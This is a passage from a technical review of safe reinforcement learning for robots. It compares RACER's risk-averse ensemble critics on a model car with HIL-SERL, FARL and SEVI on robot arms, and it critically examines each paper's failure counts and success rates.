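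Suppose one critic predicts a return of 100 for certain, and another predicts 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to combine them:

- *Average the separate results.* The first critic's worst tenth averages 100 and the second's averages 0, so the mean is 50.
- *Mix the predictions first.* The mixture gives 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Its worst tenth consists entirely of failures and averages 0.

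RACER mixes the critics' predictions first. If a slower action had a certain return of 40, RACER's policy would choose it over the uncertain action, but a policy using the other method would not. If both critics had predicted a certain return of 100, both methods would have given 100, so RACER's extra caution comes entirely from the critics' disagreement.

Stachowicz and Levine state as a theorem that mixing the critics' outcomes first never gives a higher value than averaging the separate results. Their printed proof wrongly treats the mixture as a weighted sum of returns, but the theorem is correct. Averaging separately includes the worst tenth of every critic's outcomes, however good those outcomes are. The mixture's worst tenth can come entirely from the most pessimistic critic, so its average can only be equal or lower.

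Disagreement doesn't always add caution. In a counterexample from the paper, α is 0.5, one critic predicts 100 or 50 with equal probability, and the other predicts 100 or −50 with equal probability. The worst half of the first critic's distribution averages 50 and the worst half of the second's averages −50, for a mean of 0. The mixture's worst half contains the same 50 and −50, so it also averages 0. The paper reports that such cases are unusual among randomly generated smooth distributions, where the added caution closely followed the amount of disagreement about bad outcomes. That check did not use critics trained on driving.

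One critic's prediction of failure also counts for less in a large ensemble. If one of ten critics predicts a 20 per cent chance of failure and the others predict none, the mixture has a 2 per cent chance of failure, and its worst tenth still averages 80.

RACER therefore benefits from a second source of caution, which works even when the critics agree. An extra term in training makes each critic predict a narrower range of outcomes for actions within the car's current speed limit, and a wider range for the faster actions the policy would choose without the limit. The worst tenth of a wider range is worse, so untried speeds look risky.

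### A speed limit that rises with confidence

The policy outputs a steering angle and a target speed. RACER starts with a low upper limit on speed and adjusts it during training to maximise the same worst-tenth return. The limit rises if the critics predict that slightly faster driving would improve even the bad outcomes. When their predictions are uncertain, a higher limit would worsen the predicted bad outcomes, so the limit stays the same or falls.

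Cutting off every command above the limit would leave the algorithm no slope to follow. RACER instead bends the policy's output a smoothly:

limited speed = μ + η × tanh((a − μ)/η)

Here μ is the midpoint of the permitted range and η is half its width. If the range is 0 to 2 m/s, a request for 1.2 m/s stays at about 1.2 m/s and a request for 4 m/s becomes just under 2 m/s. Raising the upper limit to 3 m/s hardly changes the first result but increases the second to 2.9 m/s. The car can therefore speed up without relearning how to drive slowly.

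The car still has to fail before its critics learn what failure looks like, but the limit makes the first failures slow. This idea is older than RACER. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained a model car and a small drone to have gentle collisions first and speed up later. Several neural networks predicted a score for the danger ahead, and the planner converted it into a cautious probability of collision:

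P = L(average score + λ × spread of the scores)

L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and λ sets the degree of caution. The penalty for a predicted collision was proportional to P times the square of the speed. With an average score of −3 and a λ of 1, P is about 6 per cent when the spread is 0.2 and 27 per cent when it is 2. At the larger spread, the robot would have to slow to less than half its speed to keep the penalty the same.

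Kahn and colleagues' robot could thus slow down in one unfamiliar corner and drive fast elsewhere. RACER's limit is a single number for the whole course, so the policy itself has to slow the car for particular corners. But RACER needs no model of how the vehicle moves, whereas Kahn's planner assumed an approximate one.

### Six failures on a real course

Stachowicz and Levine trained the car on a figure-of-eight course and compared RACER with SAC, the algorithm FastRLAP's learner was based on. The plotted training runs last about 20 minutes.

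| Learner | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Final lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

The paper's introduction claims that RACER cut failures by more than half, but the table shows a cut of exactly half. The counts are too small to be strong evidence that RACER fails less often. If both learners were equally likely to fail, RACER would still have two or fewer of the six failures about one time in three, and both high-speed failures would be SAC's one time in four. The table gives a single figure for each learner, with no spread across repeated runs, so the 14 per cent gain in speed could also be partly luck.

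The results fit RACER's design, since its failures occurred at low speed, where they were less likely to damage the car. But SAC had no rising speed limit, and the team did not test RACER on the real car with any of its parts removed. A simple schedule that raised the speed cap every few minutes might have prevented the same high-speed failures.

### Rollovers in simulation

The stronger evidence comes from a simulated off-road car with suspension. It drove towards random goals on flat or bumpy ground for 250,000 steps, and each rollover ended the episode. The table gives averages over five training runs. The safety critic is a second network that rejects actions it predicts will be unsafe. WCSAC is an earlier CVaR method whose critic can predict only bell curves.

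| Learner | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| SAC with a penalty for failure | 273 | 5.93 m/s | 315 | 4.24 m/s |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 m/s | 265 | 3.99 m/s |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 m/s | 445 | 3.85 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
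| RACER without the adaptive speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

On flat ground, SAC rolled over about once every 870 steps and RACER about once every 3,600. The difference of 218 rollovers is about six times the standard deviation of SAC's results, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with the safety critic is less fair, because its inventors meant it to learn about danger beforehand from unsafe practice, and here it had to learn while driving.

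The last two rows show the effect of removing one part of the method. Removing the speed limit raised rollovers by more than half on both surfaces, mostly early in training. Removing the treatment of epistemic uncertainty raised them by 77 per cent on flat ground and 65 per cent on bumpy ground. Both versions still rolled over less than half as often as SAC, so much of the benefit probably comes from the distributional critic and the worst-tenth objective, which both versions kept. When Stachowicz and Levine varied α, they got far fewer rollovers at about 0.9 than at 0.

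They also looked at the critics' predictions just before a rollover. In one case, only one critic in the ensemble assigned some probability to failure. As soon as it did, the worst-tenth return dropped, while the average predicted return remained high. In a second case, the car began to tip and the policy saved it by steering in the direction of the roll, a manoeuvre that human off-road drivers use but nobody had programmed.

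A low failure count can mislead if the robot barely moves. On a simulated two-legged runner that had to stay upright, WCSAC fell 14 times, compared with 11 for RACER and 152 for SAC. But WCSAC's average speed was 0.03 m/s, compared with 9.61 m/s for RACER.

### Whether fewer failures make a faster car

Stachowicz and Levine conclude that reducing failures during training leads to a better final policy. They suggest that a critic trained to predict averages is very sensitive to rare, extreme results, so each crash distorts its estimates elsewhere. Fewer crashes would leave more of the network's capacity for learning to drive. The ReBound experiments make this mechanism plausible, since an ordinary critic could not reproduce the steep fall in value before a crash.

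The results don't isolate the effect of crashing less, however, because RACER also differs from SAC in its critic and its objective. Stachowicz and Levine note that distributional critics tend to help a network learn useful features, which could make the car faster even if it crashed just as often.

The reduced versions of RACER test the claim better because they share most of its design, but their results give it little support. Without the speed limit, the car had 57 per cent more rollovers on flat ground and finished no slower. Without the treatment of epistemic uncertainty, it was slower on flat ground but not on bumpy ground, although the paper reports the loss of speed without mentioning this difference.

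The best evidence that fewer crashes made the car faster comes from the experiment with α. With the same type of critic, moderate caution produced a faster car than no caution. But changing α also changes the objective the policy is trained to maximise, so fewer crashes are only one possible cause. A direct test would keep the objective fixed and change only how many crashes the critic learns from.

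Other work suggests that caution usually slows learning or reduces performance. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that learners trained only on bad outcomes give little weight to their most successful runs and so may need more practice. It recommends maximising the average return while keeping CVaR within a limit. Wendl and colleagues varied the uncertainty penalty in SOOPER and found that a larger penalty met the safety constraint more reliably but reduced performance. The two sets of results are compatible if a little caution prevents disruptive crashes and any more only slows the car down.

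### Why the method is not a safety constraint

According to Stachowicz and Levine, eliminating failures would probably require more knowledge of the task. CVaR penalises failure but does not forbid it. Suppose a slow line always returns 60, while a fast line returns 100 but has a 3 per cent chance of a rollover, which returns 0. The worst tenth of the fast line's returns averages 70, so the policy chooses the fast line and the car rolls over about once in 33 attempts. The policy would make the same choice even with perfectly accurate critics.

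That can be a reasonable bargain for a light model car, but not for a vehicle heavy enough to kill someone.

The method also needs a set of cautious actions that are safe from the start. For this car, driving slowly is usually enough, but a walking robot may have no such option in mid-stride. The speed limit also offers little protection against hazards that are dangerous at any speed, such as a ledge. Disagreement among the critics doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

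### Later work on disagreement as protection

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the RACER comparison on another real car, but two projects from 2026 use similar ideas. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. Their policy maximises the average of the critics' separate CVaRs, which is the less cautious of the two methods above. They use disagreement between the critics to make a safety filter stricter. In the example with two critics, whose CVaRs are 100 and 0, the policy's objective would be 50. The standard deviation would also be 50, which is large and would tighten the filter. When the critics agree, the filter relaxes, which avoids needless braking.

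Li and colleagues also try to stop the critics from becoming too alike by training each one on its own random selection of the data and including in each a second network with fixed random weights. The critic's target includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which may be a weakness. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) warns that applying a risk measure to a total that contains such a bonus can harm performance, because the bonus is not part of the real return. RACER's published formulas contain no such bonus.

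The closest evidence from hardware comes from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its method keeps several models of how the robot might behave and accepts a policy only if the predicted cost stays within a budget under every one. Suppose the budget is 10 and five models predict costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13. A check on the average, which is 5, would accept the policy, but this method rejects it because the fifth prediction exceeds the budget. Adding models that predict lower costs would not change that result, whereas in RACER's mixture they would dilute the high prediction.

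The team tested a version with an ensemble of neural networks on a real race car, using much the same task and collision cost as SOOPER's test. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training. This supports having a learner act on its most worrying predictions as well as the average one, though three runs on one obstacle course are a small sample.

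The stricter rule also needs more preparation than RACER. Vignola and colleagues first trained the models on recorded driving from the real car. They relied on motion capture to measure the car's position, and their method assumes separate episodes, so in practice someone has to reset the car by hand.

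## Robot arms: human corrections and learned failure prediction

A robot arm on a workbench can bend a connector, break a glass or push a part out of its own reach. Practice then stops until a person replaces or retrieves the object. Some researchers keep an operator beside the arm to correct it while it learns. Others record failures and recoveries beforehand, and train a program to predict failures and steer the arm away from them.

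### How corrections enter the learner's data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present a system called HIL-SERL. Its policy receives camera images and readings from the arm's own sensors. For each new task, the work goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from these to recognise success, and the policy earns a reward only when the classifier reports it.
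2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The policy starts to practise. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse if the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.

The program keeps the demonstrations in one replay buffer and the robot's own experience in another, and draws half of every training batch from each. The policy's own steps go only into the experience buffer, but the operator's corrections go into both. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstrated steps and 2,000 corrected ones, and the experience buffer holds 32,000 steps. Each corrected step is then nine times as likely to enter a batch as one of the policy's own.

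H-DSAC, which trained the Tianjin campus vehicle, assumes that every correction is better than the action it replaces. HIL-SERL's critic instead values a correction by whether success follows and how soon, so the policy can become faster than the person who taught it. In the task of inserting a memory card, the discount factor is 0.97 and the policy acts ten times a second, so finishing in 4.8 seconds is worth 2.9 times as much as finishing in 8.3 seconds.

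The operator also has to avoid intervening too much. If a person regularly takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the critic overestimates the value of the situations the policy gets into, and training can become unstable. Luo and colleagues recommend making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. A supervisor who cared only about safety would probably step in earlier and for longer, so following this advice means giving up some protection for faster learning.

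A low-level controller adds a second layer of protection. In tasks that involve contact, it makes the arm act like a spring, pushing harder the further it is from its target position. A limit on that distance caps the force. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm (both invented figures), the steady push could not exceed 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The arm can then try random movements without pressing hard enough to break most objects.

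### What the operator's hours achieved

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies and tested each one 100 times. For most tasks, the imitation learner in the table had the same number of episodes and corrections but only copied the person's actions.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps of assembling a motherboard | 1 to 2.5 h each | 26 to 95% | 100% |
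| Three steps of assembling a shelf | 1 to 2 h each | 35 to 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% |

The abstract gives the training time as 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took six hours. Tech Briefs, a technology magazine, reports that the robots learned to assemble a motherboard within one to two hours, but the four policies for that job took 6.25 hours to train in total.

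Even so, the success rates are impressive. After 100 successes in 100 trials, the true failure rate is at most about 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, though only for conditions like those in the tests. The arm's starting position in the motherboard tasks varied by a few centimetres, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. They did deliberately disturb the robot in some tests. When someone forced a gripper open halfway through a task, for instance, the arm grasped the object again and carried on.

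The corrections mattered most for precise work. In a comparison, the policy learned without corrections but with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. It inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of trials and never fitted the dashboard, but it flipped the object in the pan every time.

Luo and colleagues measured the share of time steps in each episode that the operator controlled. On the tasks they plotted, this share eventually fell to zero as training went on. The operator had to take over for long stretches early in training, but only briefly later. The share did not fall steadily with the imitation learner.

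A falling intervention rate doesn't shorten the operator's shift, because someone still has to watch for the next mistake. Training took 21.5 hours for ten policies, excluding the Jenga and pan tasks, where corrections are hard to give. The Jenga policy learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, without live corrections, so an operator could not save the tower once the whip was moving.

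It is unknown how much damage the operator prevented. Luo and colleagues say training did not damage the delicate motherboard parts, and the assembled computer started up. They report success, speed and interventions, but not the number of dropped parts, jams or excessive forces.

### Fewer corrections, but still an operator

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several later projects that use human corrections to fine-tune larger models, specifically vision-language-action models, the type that TakeVLA trained to drive. The method still takes human work for every new task. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, trained an arm on five tasks, each starting with 20 successful demonstrations followed by human corrections.

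*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effort by detecting when the policy's exploration is not making progress and moving the arm back to a more promising state. Compared with the best earlier methods, it cut human interventions by 57 per cent and raised the average success rate by 8.6 per cent.

That does not necessarily mean 57 per cent fewer working hours. In the later *UniIntervene++*, a person can still override the robot as a separate layer of safety, but this works only if someone is watching.

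Giving good corrections also gets harder as robots become more complex. *ROVE* (2026) treats interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality. It also cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot's posture jump. A takeover meant to prevent an accident could therefore cause a sudden movement.

### Failures that a person has to put right

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, try to reduce "intervention-requiring failures", which are failures during learning that usually need a person to fix because simple scripts and automatic resets cannot. Their examples include spilled water, broken glass, objects knocked out of reach and damage to the arm. Their definition is close to RACER's practical meaning of "catastrophe". It covers both a ball that rolls out of bounds and a shattered vase, so the number of such failures is a poor measure of harm.

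Their method, FARL, starts with a policy that has learned from recordings and then improves it by trial and error on the arm. Before this practice begins, the operator records three kinds of demonstration:

- Task demonstrations show the arm doing the job.
- Recovery demonstrations start close to a failure and lead away from it.
- Failure demonstrations show the arm failing.

The recovery policy first imitates the recovery demonstrations, and an RL algorithm then refines it using recorded data alone. It stays fixed once the arm starts to practise, because failures are too scarce to train it further.

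A world model learns from the task and failure demonstrations. It predicts how the situation will change after an action and whether a failure will occur. Before each movement, the program uses this model to play the policy's next few actions forward and adds up the predicted risk:

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

Each c is the predicted probability of failure at one step, H is the number of steps ahead, and γ makes later risks count for less. If C exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Suppose γ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.3 and the next three probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Then C is 0.09 + 0.324, or about 0.41, so the recovery policy takes over two steps before the step with the 0.4 probability of failure.

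This sum serves as FARL's safety critic. An ordinary safety critic estimates total future risk directly, without predicting the steps in between. When Li and colleagues used one instead in simulation, the number of episodes with a failure rose by 14 to 92 per cent, depending on the task. The largest rise came in a game of football, where the ball keeps rolling after the arm has hit it.

They also replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searched the world model for safe actions. Failures rose by 11 to 130 per cent, so the human recovery demonstrations seem to contain something the planner could not easily find.

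Across four simulated tasks, FARL had 43.6 per cent fewer episodes with a failure than the same learner without protection. But it still had between 879 and 3,393 such episodes per task in a million steps of practice. The world model used in simulation had also learned from 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps containing failures, far more than anyone would want to collect with real glassware.

### Whether the policy learns the right lesson

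When the recovery policy takes over, FARL records that policy's action and trains the task policy on it with PPO. SafeExplorer's analysis of walking robots showed that a policy-gradient update can point in the wrong direction if it treats another policy's actions as the learner's own. FARL appears to be vulnerable to the same error.

Li and colleagues offer a theorem in support of their method. Let p be the probability that the policy proposes a risky action, δ the average advantage of safe actions over risky ones, and ε the probability that the recovery policy's own action is unsafe. The theorem puts the improvement from replacing risky actions at no less than

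p × δ × (1 − ε) − (a term that grows with ε)

If p is 0.1, δ is 5 and ε is 0.1, the first part is 0.45. The method therefore helps most when the policy often proposes unsafe actions and the recovery policy is reliable. But the theorem assumes that safe actions are better for the task. It also compares the actions the arm carries out with those the policy proposed, so it doesn't show that the policy would choose better actions with the recovery policy switched off.

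### Three tasks on a real arm

The hardware tests used a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm that acted about five times a second. In one task, it pushed an object to a place behind a wall, and any contact with the wall counted as breaking the object. In another, it pushed an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving. In a third, it kicked a ball towards a target on uneven turf without letting it cross a boundary.

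Training with each method lasted 50 episodes per task. On average, FARL reduced failures by 73.1 per cent. The paper's chart of these results counts failing state-action pairs, so a collision lasting several steps may count several times.

| Task | Return without protection, before and after practice | Return with FARL, before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
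| Moving flower | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Football | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The paper also reports that FARL raised performance by 11.3 per cent on average. This figure matches the average rise in FARL's own return during practice. By the same calculation, the unprotected learner's return rose by 15.0 per cent.

FARL finished ahead on two of the tasks, but it had started ahead on both. In football, the unprotected learner gained more during practice, so FARL's final lead came entirely from its head start. With the moving flower, FARL gained more, though most of its final lead was there from the start. Li and colleagues state on the project's website that both versions began with the same policy and the same amount of exploration noise. FARL's head start may therefore come from its recovery policy, or from chance, since the returns before practice varied widely. The experiment shows that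 the arm can fail much less often and still improve, but not that preventing failures makes it learn faster.

### When the prediction itself is unreliable

A model that has seen few failures may rate an unfamiliar action as safe only because it has no evidence to the contrary. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore checks both the predicted risk and how much evidence supports it. RACER detected a lack of evidence from disagreement among several critics, whereas SEVI's safety critic outputs both the risk and its uncertainty.

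For each proposed action, the critic produces an estimated risk and three further numbers. One of them, ν, measures how much evidence supports the estimate, while α and β describe how much the data scatter. The uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1))

The recovery policy takes over when either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. For the USB task on the real arm, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose the critic estimates an action's risk at 0.2, with α at 3 and β at 1. If ν is 5, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the arm carries out the action. If ν is 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over, even though the estimated risk is the same.

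Training penalises the critic for assigning strong evidence to a wrong estimate. This doesn't guarantee that ν will be low for every unfamiliar action, so Shithil and Liu tested the critic by training it on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recordings from one region of failures. Its uncertainty in that region fell with more data.

The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures. Its reward was the negative of the predicted risk, and an imitation term kept its actions close to the person's. The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes both tests. Early in training, control can therefore switch back and forth when the arm is near failure. Yang and colleagues used a forecast to reduce this switching on their simulated walking robot.

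### Unsafe events while plugging in a USB cable

The hardware task was to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. The team trained each method in three separate three-hour runs and tested each final policy 50 times. SERL, shown in the table, is the forerunner of HIL-SERL and uses demonstrations but no live corrections.

| Method | Final success | Unsafe events per run |
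|---|---|---|
| SERL, no protection | 71% | 56 |
| Penalty for unsafe events | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery triggered by an ordinary safety critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, triggered by risk alone | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

SEVI's arm had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, compared with every three minutes for SERL. Adding the uncertainty test roughly halved the number of unsafe events, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. The final policy also succeeded more often, so the extra caution does not seem to have held back its learning.

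Shithil and Liu emphasise the critic's speed. It took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the hardware task, while an ensemble of critics took 8.2 milliseconds. But the arm acted only ten times a second, leaving 100 milliseconds for each decision, so either would have been fast enough. The saving would matter more on a robot that reacts hundreds of times a second.

### Operator hours against recorded failures

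| | HIL-SERL | FARL | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work before practice | About 5 min of examples for the reward, 20 to 30 demonstrations | 30 to 60 min of demonstrations per task | 50 task demonstrations, 200 recoveries, failure demonstrations, 100 runs to set the thresholds |
| Human work during practice | Watching and correcting, usually for 1 to 2.5 h | Putting the remaining failures right | Putting the remaining failures right |
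| Failures during practice | No count | 73.1% fewer than without protection | 15 per run, compared with 56 |

SEVI requires considerable preparation. The 350 demonstrations, recoveries and threshold runs would take 70 minutes if each lasted 12 seconds, the episode limit in the USB task, and resets and failure demonstrations would add to that. For a single three-hour run, SEVI saves a modest amount of human time compared with constant supervision, and someone still has to be near enough to deal with an unsafe event every 12 minutes.

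The time saved grows if a laboratory repeats the training. SEVI's 70 minutes of preparation, spread over three runs, comes to less than 25 minutes per run, while an operator would have to watch all nine hours.

HIL-SERL also learned to pick up and plug in a USB connector. Its policy succeeded in all 100 trials after 2.5 hours with live corrections, compared with 83 per cent for SEVI after three hours without them. The setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an operator does more than protect the robot, because corrections also teach the policy how to finish the task. SEVI's recovery policy only moves the arm out of danger.

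To record failure demonstrations for FARL, the operator deliberately steered the arm into the failures it was likely to have later. This only takes time when a block stands in for a fragile object, but with real glasses the operator would have to break some or find a convincing substitute.

### A kind of failure missing from the data

Neither paper reports a decisive test of whether the predictor can prevent kinds of failure absent from its training data. Such a test would remove one kind, such as every snagged cable, from the data and then count how many snags the predictor prevents. Li and colleagues chose failure demonstrations to resemble the failures they expected and leave unseen kinds to future work.

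The closest evidence comes from SEVI's tests under changed conditions. In the USB task, its critic detected 82 per cent of unsafe runs in familiar surroundings, but only 57 per cent after the team added distracting objects and changed the cable layout. The kinds of failure stayed the same, so a new kind could well be harder to detect.

False alarms on safe runs also fell, from 14 to 9 per cent. The critic therefore raised fewer alarms in unfamiliar conditions on both safe and unsafe runs, although the uncertainty test is meant to raise more. The critic still did better than an ensemble of critics, whose detection rate fell from 82 to 43 per cent.

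In principle, the uncertainty test can catch a new kind of failure if the situation that leads to it looks unfamiliar. It is unlikely to help when the situation looks ordinary, such as when a glass has a crack that the camera doesn't show. An attentive operator might also miss the crack, but would recognise the first broken glass as a failure without having seen an example. A learned predictor needs new data to do that, much as the Atari blocker needed corrected labels after the policy found a new way to lose lives.

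Even when SEVI detects a danger, its recovery can also be unsafe. When its critic is uncertain, SEVI switches to a recovery policy that learned from a limited set of near-failures, and nothing checks that policy's actions before the arm carries them out. Backing away from a USB slot is usually safe, but if the cable has snagged on another part, the same movement could pull that part loose.
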